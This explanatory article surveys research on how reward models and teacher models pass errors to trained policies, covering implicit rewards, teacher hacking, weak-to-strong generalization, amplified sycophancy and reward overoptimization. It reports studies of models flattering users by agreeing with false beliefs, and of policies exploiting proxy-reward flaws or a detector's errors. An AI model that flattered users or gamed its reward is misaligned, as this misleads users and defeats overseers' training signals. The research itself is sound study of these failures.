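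In a more realistic experiment, Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback.

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The last row shows that implicit rewards are not always worse on new data. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the ordinary reward models and the implicit rewards were both close to guessing on chat and code. On a different mathematics test, however, the ordinary reward models ranked 98.8 percent of pairs correctly, and the implicit rewards 51.5 percent.

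These results only partly agree with Lin and colleagues'. Ordinary reward models did better in both studies on unfamiliar chat, summaries and answers to questions, which made up most of the unfamiliar datasets in the earlier study and where the main change may have been in wording. But when Lin and colleagues trained a Gemma model on UltraFeedback and tested it on reasoning problems, the implicit reward scored 11 points below the ordinary reward model. After training on a different chat dataset, it scored 12 points above. The two studies differ even on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, where implicit rewards scored 75 to 82 percent in Lin and colleagues' experiments and averaged under 65 percent in Razin and colleagues'. There is good evidence for how wording affects implicit rewards, but the size of their disadvantage seems to depend heavily on the model and its training, and the evidence on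 mathematics and code is mixed.

In *RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a Tulu 3 model trained with DPO also did worse than ordinary reward models. It ranked 55.4 percent of pairs correctly, while four ordinary reward models of about the same size scored between 61.9 and 70.0 percent. The comparison was not controlled, because the ordinary models had different training data.

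The policies in these comparisons were trained with DPO. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) provides indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. Hamidieh and colleagues used GRPO to train 20 copies of a small Qwen model, each on a different simple measure of text, such as formality, readability or variety of vocabulary. On the same answers, the 20 policies' log-probability ratios varied in only about half as many independent directions as the 20 rewards did. If each policy's implicit reward had matched the reward it was trained on, the two numbers should have been roughly equal. Training therefore seems to have removed some of the differences between the rewards. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that the reference model may offer only a few kinds of change that are easy to amplify, whatever the reward.

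### Good answers from policies that rank badly

People who use a policy see the answers it writes, not how it would rank another model's answers. If its own answers score well, its disagreement with the teacher on a fixed set of pairs may not matter.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, provide good evidence for this view. Using the same loss function, they trained offline policies on a fixed set of pairs and online policies on pairs those policies had just written, labeled by a preference model trained on the fixed set. A larger preference model served as the gold standard. Online policies generally had higher win rates at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Yet their implicit rewards ranked the fixed pairs correctly no more than about half the time, compared with 60 to 70 percent for offline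 policies. They explain that online training keeps replacing the pairs as the policy changes, so the policy improves its writing without learning to classify any fixed set.

Conversely, a policy's implicit reward can rank answers well even when the policy can't generate a correct one. Razin and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Its implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3 percent of new pairs, but the model could not write a single valid route. Training can make a correct answer many times more likely and still leave it too unlikely to appear.

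Chen and colleagues found that, early in a single DPO run, the policy's win rate rose along with its ranking accuracy, measured by the probabilities it gave to answers. Once the policy's weights had moved far from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. They suspect that widening the gaps between answers eventually damages writing abilities that the model acquired in pretraining. Some of the probability may also move to text outside the pairs, which Fisch and colleagues' analysis of DPO allows. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, even the preferred answers in the fixed pairs became less likely during training, with the largest drop under offline training.

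So the reply is right about the quality of answers, which win rates and gold rewards measure directly. But high scores don't show that a policy ranks answers as its teacher does, even among the answers it writes itself. An ideal policy would rank its own answers accurately by implicit reward. None of Tang and colleagues' policies, online or offline, ranked its own answers significantly better than chance. Two answers from one policy may be close in quality and hard to rank, but the result still suggests that these policies were far from ideal.

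The ranking matters in practice when developers use it for further training, as in Lin and colleagues' extra rounds of DPO. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the change in a teacher's probabilities during reinforcement learning as an implicit reward and trains another model on it. Other developers use implicit rewards to score the individual steps of a solution. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out a mismatch in one such method, which fits the reward to whether the complete answer is correct but applies it to unfinished answers. In all these uses, errors in the policy's ranking carry over into the next model's training signal.

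The tests measure different senses in which a policy can preserve its teacher's values. Accuracy by implicit reward shows whether the policy has kept the teacher's ranking of answers, which is the weakest sense. Accuracy by probability shows which of two given answers the policy is more likely to write, which depends on the reference model as well as the teacher. A policy whose own answers score well has kept the teacher's values in the sense that matters most to users, at least on the prompts tested.

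None of these measures can establish that a policy has the same objective as its teacher, but the paraphrase experiment shows one way the objectives can differ. The models had learned to favor particular phrases that express agreement rather than agreement itself, and a test using only those phrases could not have distinguished the two.

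## Which of the teacher's mistakes reach the student

A student policy copies its teacher imperfectly, so it may miss some of the teacher's mistakes as well as some of the teacher's knowledge. Some mistakes hardly affect training, and a few speed it up. The student copies others almost exactly, especially those that follow a pattern it can learn.

### Where a reward model's errors come from

Some of the teacher's errors start in the comparisons it is trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small open reward model trained partly on Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. The model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26 percent of these pairs. In 8 percent of all pairs, the extra training introduced the error, since an earlier version not trained on the comparisons had scored the preferred answer higher.

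Many of the disagreements may reflect doubtful labels. Revel and colleagues had a GPT-4 model judge the same pairs. It agreed with the human choice in 86 percent of the pairs where both versions of the reward model had also agreed with it, but in only 34 percent of the pairs where both had disagreed. The GPT-4 model and the reward model could be making the same mistake about what counts as "helpful", but Revel and colleagues also found that much of the disagreement came from ambiguous pairs.

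The reward model had also learned to score style. Training on these comparisons reduced the advantage of an eloquent text over an otherwise similar one from 1.40 points to 0.81. Rewriting answers in a more positive tone made the model more likely to disagree with people.

Other biases exist before anyone collects a comparison. Developers build reward models from existing language models, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of the original model's leanings remain. The study tested 10 leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, using questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer, so the results didn't depend on which answers a model wrote. The researchers then compared how the models ranked words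 that psychologists had sorted by the values they express. *Agency* words, such as "success" and "skills", concern a person's own goals, while *communion* words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships with others.

Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, so a general preference for certain words can't explain it. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring words, but the gap was smaller for the Llama-based models, which averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with five and none for the Gemma-based models.

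Christian and colleagues found the same split in the token probabilities of the underlying language models, even before instruction tuning. They also calculated the implicit reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model. The raw log ratio gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would write, so they weighted it by the average of the two models' probabilities. "Freedom" then had the highest score of about 85,000 tokens, and "Love" the second lowest. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes.

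The public reward models also differed in their training, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using the same data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the difference. A reward model built on a Qwen model still differed from both after that many. Two public reward models showed a large gap even after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write.

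Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer, but where the comparisons don't determine a choice, the base model's leaning can. Christian and colleagues infer the effect on policies from the top-scoring words, which is weaker evidence than training policies would give. But if a developer builds the policy and its reward model from the same family, the leaning enters the ideal-policy formula twice, through the reference model and through the reward.

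### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Whether a wrong score matters depends on what it does to the policy during training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify errors by their effect on how quickly the true reward rises. In the simplest case, where changing one answer's logit leaves the others alone, training pushes up the logit of answer y at the rate

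π(y) × ( r(y) − V )

Here V is the policy's current average reward, and r(y) − V is the answer's *advantage*. A likely answer that is slightly better than average can therefore get a stronger push than an excellent answer that the policy rarely gives.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Push with true rewards | Push if the mediocre answer scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | +0.035 | +0.0475 |
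| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.025 |
| Bad | 0.45 | 0 | −0.135 | −0.0225 |

With the true rewards, the average is 0.30. The mediocre answer scores only 0.20 above that, but training pushes it up almost three times as hard as the best answer because the policy gives it ten times as often. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.05, and training pushes the mediocre answer down and the best answer up. The error is *beneficial* because it steers the policy away from a merely adequate answer.

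Even when the scores are correct, training can make the best answer less likely. Suppose the policy gives the best answer 1 percent of the time, the mediocre one 70 percent and the bad one 29 percent. The best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.006 and the mediocre answer's at 0.098. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer loses probability even though its logit is rising. Once nearly all the probability is on the mediocre answer, little variation in reward is left to learn from, so progress almost stops.

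Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long. If p is the best answer's initial probability, escaping the mediocre answer takes time at least proportional to p^(−14/13), while training with the beneficial error takes time at most proportional to 1/p. The difference grows without limit as p shrinks, but these bounds guarantee only a modest ratio. When p is one in a million, the first bound is about 2.9 times the second, ignoring constants.

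An error is *benign* if it has little effect. In the original example, scoring the bad answer 0.1 instead of 0 is benign because 0.1 is still well below the average, so training still pushes the answer down. Errors on answers the policy almost never gives are also benign, because the push is proportional to an answer's probability. But the proof of this covers only a limited training time, and the longer the training, the rarer the answer has to be, so an unlikely answer with an inflated score could still matter in a long training run.

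The most familiar harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one, which rewards the policy for settling on the bad answer. A smaller error can also do harm. If the reward model scores the bad answer 0.6, the best answer still has the highest score, but the average score is now 0.57. Because the bad answer scores above the average, training makes it more likely, and the policy may get stuck on it.

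This classification describes training without a KL penalty. With a penalty, whether an error helps can depend on β. Suppose the reference model gives the three answers in the table their original probabilities, and the teacher wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0. With β = 1, this error lowers the ideal policy's average true reward from 0.39 to 0.36, because much of the probability the mediocre answer loses goes to the bad answer. With β = 0.1, nearly all of it goes to the best answer, and the average rises from 0.97 to 0.999.

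Shang and colleagues' proofs also rely on three simplifications: the policy's logits are linear in fixed features of the answers, training follows the exact gradient instead of an estimate from samples, and there is only one prompt. When answers share features, changing one answer's logit also changes the others'. A mediocre answer may therefore help the policy find the best one if the two are similar, or keep the policy from ever finding it if they are not.

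An experiment with a real language model supports the idea that mediocre answers can trap a policy. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow two instructions at once, where one instruction might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction the answer satisfied, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. But the initial success rates don't fully determine which reward works better. In some cases where one instruction was much easier, partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

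The theory also suggests a better way to choose a reward model. Ordinary ranking accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues' *harm-aware accuracy* ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answers all score below the policy's current average, since training would push them down anyway. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and used a separate gold model to measure the gain in reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less reward. Adding a weight for how likely the policy was to write the answers in each comparison did not consistently help.

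Even so, no version of accuracy had a rank correlation above 0.4 with the gain, and some correlations were negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation for a single policy would need to be about 0.56 to be statistically significant. The improvement also appeared with another dataset and another gold model, so it is probably real, but harm-aware accuracy still predicts poorly which reward model will train the best policy.

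### Teacher hacking

When a student is distilled from a language model, it can get worse as it copies its teacher more closely. This is called teacher hacking, and it is the counterpart of overoptimization. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) tested when it happens.

To measure it, they used an "oracle" language model with 3 billion parameters to represent the ideal behavior. For the summarization task, a smaller teacher and a still smaller student trained on the oracle's answers to 25,000 prompts. The student then learned to match the teacher's token probabilities on another 200,000 prompts. On separate test prompts, the researchers measured the student's distance from the teacher, as anyone distilling a model can, and also its distance from the oracle, which can be measured only with this design.

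When the student trained for 50 passes on a fixed set of the teacher's answers, its distance from the teacher kept shrinking, even on prompts it had not seen, but its distance from the oracle first fell and then rose. This isn't ordinary overfitting, where the student would stop getting closer to the teacher on new prompts.

Tiapkin and colleagues also found a warning sign of hacking that doesn't require an oracle. When either the teacher or the student wrote new answers throughout training, the student's distance from the teacher followed a power law. Each doubling of training time reduced the distance by about the same proportion, which plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. When the answers were fixed, the curve bent away from this line at about the time hacking began. A developer could watch for this bend, although it doesn't prove by itself that the student is moving away from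 the right behavior.

Hacking did not occur when the student trained on fresh answers, or when training on fixed ones stopped after one to three passes. To test whether variety was responsible, the researchers kept the number of fixed answers the same but drew them from half or a fifth as many prompts, with two or five answers to each. The student approached the teacher about as quickly as before, but its distance from the oracle grew more. Using more answers per prompt with the full set of prompts reduced hacking. This is plausibly because a student that sees the same texts repeatedly can improve by fitting details of the teacher's probabilities on those texts, while varied texts favor patterns that hold more widely.

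Fresh data removes only part of the problem. If the teacher makes the same mistake on every prompt of a certain kind, the student will keep learning it from fresh answers and can do better only by correcting it.

### Students that correct their teachers

The best-known evidence that students can do this comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The researchers, at OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a weak model in place of the people. They fine-tuned a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do. The *performance gap recovered* is

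(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 70 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A perfect copy of the supervisor would also score 60 percent, so it would recover none of the gap.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. In reward modeling, where a larger reward model learned from a smaller one's preferences, students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap, and almost never more than 20 percent.

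Burns and colleagues improved the language results by adding a loss term that favored confident predictions, even when these contradicted the supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the share of the gap recovered rose from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *weak to strong generalization*, this method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". For reward modeling, it worked best to first fine-tune the student on relevant text without labels.

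The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. In reward modeling, when the student was far larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required the correct labels. The decline came much sooner than teacher hacking did in Tiapkin and colleagues' experiments, where the students were smaller than their teachers and less accurate at first. Burns and colleagues' students, by contrast, already had knowledge that copying a weak supervisor could override.

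Larger students nevertheless matched the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones. Capacity alone can't explain this, because a larger model should be able to copy anything more easily. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, which is consistent with the low fidelity that Stanton and colleagues found in ordinary distillation.

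Theorists have offered several explanations for the correction. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three assumptions from earlier theories: the student has more capacity than the teacher, it is regularized more strongly or differently, or its training stops before it learns the teacher's errors. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show in simple models that stronger regularization lets a student smooth out errors that an under-regularized teacher picked up from its own data. In another of their models, the teacher conveys the easy parts of a task, and the student supplies the hard parts from its pretraining.

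More recent experiments suggest that the corrections may not carry over to new data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on the preferences of much smaller ones, then tested them on the same dataset and on others with the same broad aim. One Qwen student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data was 1.48 percentage points more accurate than its teacher on that data, but only 0.52 points more accurate on another safety dataset. Another student, trained with the confidence method on a different dataset, was more accurate than its teacher on that dataset but slightly less accurate on Anthropic's.

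Le and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on weak labels was replacing generally useful features with ones specific to the dataset, so they penalized changes to the student's internal representations. When students were trained on one helpfulness dataset and tested on another, the penalty raised their lead over the teacher from 0.60 to 4.41 points. It gave the best or equal best result in 41 of 60 comparisons. But one Qwen student trained with the penalty still scored 2.61 points below its teacher on unfamiliar data, so a student can correct its teacher on familiar data and still do worse than the teacher elsewhere.

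### Random and systematic errors

How many of a teacher's errors a student can correct depends on whether the errors follow a pattern the student can learn, not just on how accurate the teacher is. Suppose a teacher picks the wrong answer in 30 percent of pairs at random. Among many similar pairs, 70 percent of the labels are still right, so the student that fits them best will give the right answer a 70 percent chance of winning in every pair, and will therefore rank every pair correctly. Now suppose the teacher always picks the answer that sounds more confident, which is wrong in 30 percent of pairs. The student can match every label by learning the same rule, and will then make all of the teacher's mistakes. More labels help a student average out random errors, but they also make it copy a consistent rule like this one more closely.

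Burns and colleagues tested this distinction on a set of science questions, using simple classifiers built on a language model's internal features as the supervisor and student. The supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. The student was only slightly more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right. The researchers then trained students on correct labels, after randomly flipping enough of them to match the supervisor's accuracy. These students became much more accurate than the labels they were trained on.

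In a third version, the researchers added random errors to the labels of an imperfect supervisor. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been without the added errors. Training averaged out the random errors but not the systematic ones.

An error can be systematic for one student and random for another. If a teacher misjudges questions about a particular programming library, a student that can recognize such questions can learn the mistake, but to a student that can't, the wrong labels look like noise. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this precise for students that can represent only functions in a fixed linear space. For one supervisor and the simplest kind of student, the mean squared errors are

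supervisor's error = E_in + E_out

student's error = A + E_in

The student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent (E_in) and filters out the part it can't (E_out). It beats its supervisor when E_out is larger than A, the error it would still have if it trained on correct labels. In one of Li and Cai's examples, supervisors with an average error of 5 leave the student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in another. An A of 2 would produce these figures if the student inherited an error of 1 in the first case and 4 in the second.

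The most accurate of several supervisors may therefore not be the best to learn from. In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors were spread evenly in all directions, but only 0.34 when they were structured. These synthetic experiments with linear students don't show how often the two rankings differ for language models.

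Reinforcement learning can also tolerate considerable random error. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) corrupted a share of the labels used to reward answers. With up to 30 percent corrupted, most models did nearly as well on test problems as with clean labels. Qwen models tolerated up to 70 percent in mathematics and science, but on graph problems the performance of both Qwen and Llama models declined at 50 percent. In mathematics, the Llama model earned nearly the same reward during training at every level of corruption, which suggests that it was learning the wrong answers. Under Shang and colleagues' rule, a wrong label has little effect if the policy almost never writes the answer it rewards. This may be why a student already good at a subject can withstand so many wrong labels.

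A teacher's confidence in its errors also affects the student. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes earlier work in which confidently wrong labels could completely disrupt a student's learning once the data changed, and proposes learning when to trust a weak teacher's labels. But if the teacher is wrong for a consistent reason, the student can't use the teacher's confidence to detect the errors.

### Errors that teacher and student share

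A student can more easily correct a teacher's mistake if it would not have made the same mistake itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how much more often two models make the same mistakes than their accuracies would predict. Across 15 language tasks and 12 pairs of weak supervisors and strong students, students gained more from training when their initial mistakes differed more from the supervisor's (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain). Differences in accuracy between the two models explain part of this, but the correlation was still significant (−0.35) after the researchers controlled for them.

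The same experiments show that students both correct a weak supervisor and inherit from it. The researchers also trained each strong model on correct labels. On test questions that this version got right and the weak supervisor got wrong, the students trained by the supervisor were right 72 percent of the time, so they avoided most of the supervisor's mistakes that they had the ability to avoid. On questions that the supervisor got right and the strong model got wrong even after training on correct labels, the students were right 42 percent of the time, so they learned some things from the supervisor that they had not learned from correct labels for the same task.

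Mistakes that the judge and student share are harder to correct, because the judge rewards the wrong answers. In one experiment, language models graded answers without an answer key, and every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after adjustment for accuracy. A large Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51 against 41 percent). In a comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend continues, stronger judges will make fewer mistakes, but their students may correct a smaller share of those mistakes.

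Using several teachers doesn't solve this, because their disagreements reveal only the errors they don't share. Li and Cai construct two cases that differ only in the truth; the teachers, their labels and every student that could be trained on them are identical. Training on the first teacher gives the student an error 1 point higher than the teacher's in one case and 3 points lower in the other. A developer can't tell the two cases apart with any amount of unlabeled data, and so needs some labels from a trusted source. In Li and Cai's linear setting, the number of trusted labels needed to decide how much weight to give each teacher depends on the number of teachers and the noise in those labels, and doesn't grow with the size of the student.

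## How optimization enlarges a small bias in the scores

A student that copies its teacher's consistent mistakes makes them about as often as the teacher does. Training on scores can amplify a bias, because a policy can learn to give one kind of answer most of the time even if that kind scores only slightly higher. The clearest analysis of this effect concerns *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are false.

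### When a behavior becomes more common

Shapira and colleagues derive an exact condition from the ideal-policy formula. Let g be 1 for answers that show the behavior and 0 for all others. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) / Z, so the behavior's new share of answers is the average of g × exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers, divided by Z. Z is itself the average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the old share, which is the average of g, leaves

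change in share = Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the reference model's answers to the prompt. The behavior becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive, which means that answers that show the behavior have a higher average exp(r/β) than answers that don't.

Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's false belief in 30 percent of its answers, and the reward model scores each of these answers 0.5 higher than every other answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap means people prefer the agreeing answer 62 percent of the time. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5/β), which is 1.65 at β = 1 and 7.39 at β = 0.25. The table gives the ideal policy's share of agreeing answers for this reference model and for others with the same reward gap.

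| Share in the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| 30% | 41% | 76% | 99.99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Nothing changes in the top and bottom rows because the reference model never varies. For a yes-or-no behavior with an original share of p, the change in share equals

p(1 − p) × (m1 − m0) / Z

where m1 and m0 are the averages of exp(r/β) among answers with and without the behavior. If p is 0 or 1, the product is zero whatever the scores. A model that always corrects a certain misconception gives the reward model no agreeing answers to favor. Shapira and colleagues conclude that there is effectively no amplification when the reference model is confident in its own knowledge. The second row shows that this also depends on β. With a strong penalty, a 1 percent habit stays rare, but at β = 0.05 it takes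 over almost completely.

When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to a straight line in r, and the change in share is approximately Cov(g, r) / β. Whether the share rises or falls then depends only on which group of answers has the higher average score. In the example, this approximation gives an increase of 10.5 percentage points at β = 1, and the exact increase is 11.4.

When β is small, the highest scores dominate the average, and the effect on agreement can reverse. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where every agreeing answer scores 1, while corrections usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. If 5 percent of corrections score 3, corrections average 0.15. At β = 1, agreement rises from 30 to 37 percent. At β = 0.25, the few high-scoring corrections dominate, and agreement falls to 0.3 percent. A few very high-scoring agreeing answers can cause the opposite reversal, so a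 trial run with weak optimization may not show whether strong optimization will raise or lower agreement.

### Best-of-N as an amplifier

Best-of-N sampling produces the same effect without training. If answers that agree with the user always score higher than corrections, best-of-N selects a correction only when all N samples are corrections. If 30 percent of samples agree with the user and N = 4, that happens 0.7⁴ = 24 percent of the time, so the selected answer agrees with the user 76 percent of the time. With N = 16, it agrees 99.7 percent of the time.

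The size of the gap makes no difference here, since selection depends only on the order of the scores. An advantage of 0.001 would give the same 76 percent, while the ideal policy at β = 0.25 would barely respond to it. In practice, scores within each group vary, and a small average advantage changes the order less often. The general formula of Shapira and colleagues covers this case:

change in share = N × Cov( g, U^(N−1) )

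U is an answer's rank among the reference model's answers, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. A large N raises U to a high power, which leaves appreciable weight only on answers near the top. This amplifies whatever is common among the highest-scoring answers.

### How often the scores favor agreement

To find out how often real reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues added user pressure to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and in others challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored all 128 using public reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

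Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size. It was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's reply than when the user suggested an answer.

The researchers then sorted the prompts by whether the reward model favored sycophantic answers, and applied best-of-N to a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model favored it and fell on the others. This is partly true by construction, since best-of-N selects whichever kind of answer the reward model scores higher. But the scores used for sorting came from answers that one model was instructed to write, and they correctly predicted how sycophancy would change in answers another model gave without those instructions.

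The evidence about training is thinner because it comes from a single pair of models: the second model was more sycophantic after PPO than before it. Shapira and colleagues also acknowledge that the 30 to 40 percent figure may partly reflect a preference for an encouraging style. They used different instructions to obtain the two kinds of answer, which may have made the agreeing answers warmer or more assertive, and they did not control for length or tone.

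### A penalty that cancels the amplification

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would prevent training from increasing sycophancy. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference model does, they find the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary ideal policy. It is the ideal policy for a reward that subtracts a fixed amount from every agreeing answer:

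penalty = β log( m1 / m0 ), or zero if m1 is smaller than m0

In the example with a constant gap, the penalty is 0.5 at every β. It cancels the advantage and returns agreement to 30 percent without changing the relative probabilities of answers within each group. In the case with a few excellent corrections, the penalty is 0.33 at β = 1 and zero at β = 0.25, where optimization already reduces agreement. The penalty only restores the starting level of agreement, so a reference model that was already sycophantic remains sycophantic.

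The researchers did not train a policy with this penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. Training with the penalty requires a detector of agreement, and the policy might learn to exploit the detector's errors, for example by endorsing a false belief through selective framing. It also requires knowing which prompts contain a false belief, because otherwise the penalty would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

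### From one behavior to overall quality

The covariance formula also applies to answer quality when the gold reward replaces g, as in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026). The change in average gold reward is then the covariance between the gold reward and exp(proxy/β), divided by Z. A made-up example shows how this can produce overoptimization. Ordinary answers score 0 on both rewards, good answers score 2 on both, and flawed answers that the proxy overrates score 3 on the proxy and −1 on the gold reward.

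| | Ordinary | Good | Flawed | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| β = 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 1.09 | 0.64 |
| β = 0.5 | 9% | 50% | 41% | 2.23 | 0.59 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.05% | 14% | 86% | 2.86 | −0.58 |

At first, optimization mostly replaces ordinary answers with good ones, and both rewards rise. Once few ordinary answers remain, it replaces good answers with flawed ones. The gold reward then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, even though the proxy was wrong about only 1 percent of the reference model's answers.

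An error in the reward model multiplies an answer's weight by exp(error/β), which grows exponentially with the error and with 1/β. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the harm as growing exponentially too, but the loss of quality levels off once nearly every answer is flawed. In this example, the average gold reward can't fall below −1.

The formula uses only the reference model's answers, so a developer with a trusted score can estimate in advance how training on a proxy would change that score. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments, estimates of the reward gain usually settled after fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt. They needed more answers at small β, where a few rare answers account for most of the average.

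### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues used their gold and proxy reward models to make the first careful measurements of these curves. They tracked the gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Two formulas fitted the results, where the gain is measured from the starting policy and a and b are constants estimated from the data:

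best-of-N: gain in gold reward = d × (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold reward = d × (a − b log d)

The constant a describes how quickly optimization helps at first, and b how quickly the benefit declines. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of about log N − (N − 1)/N, so it would reach this peak with around 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000. They note that the formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope would be infinite.

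Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random error in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward but does not fall.

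Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. For best-of-N, both constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, *a* was almost the same for all sizes, while *b* fell as the reward model grew, so the gains shrank more slowly. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters started at a higher gold reward and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both.

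When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient β in reinforcement learning, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A policy held at a certain distance by a penalty was no better than one trained without a penalty and stopped at the same distance. The penalty raised the proxy reward at each distance, which widened the gap between the two rewards. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings. The result is compatible with the ideal-policy formula, in which β determines how far the policy moves but does not correct the scores.

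Collecting new comparisons can correct errors in the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers divide the same distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model on fresh feedback in each, the final gold reward is b × d × log k higher than with a single round. This assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, neither of which they tested.

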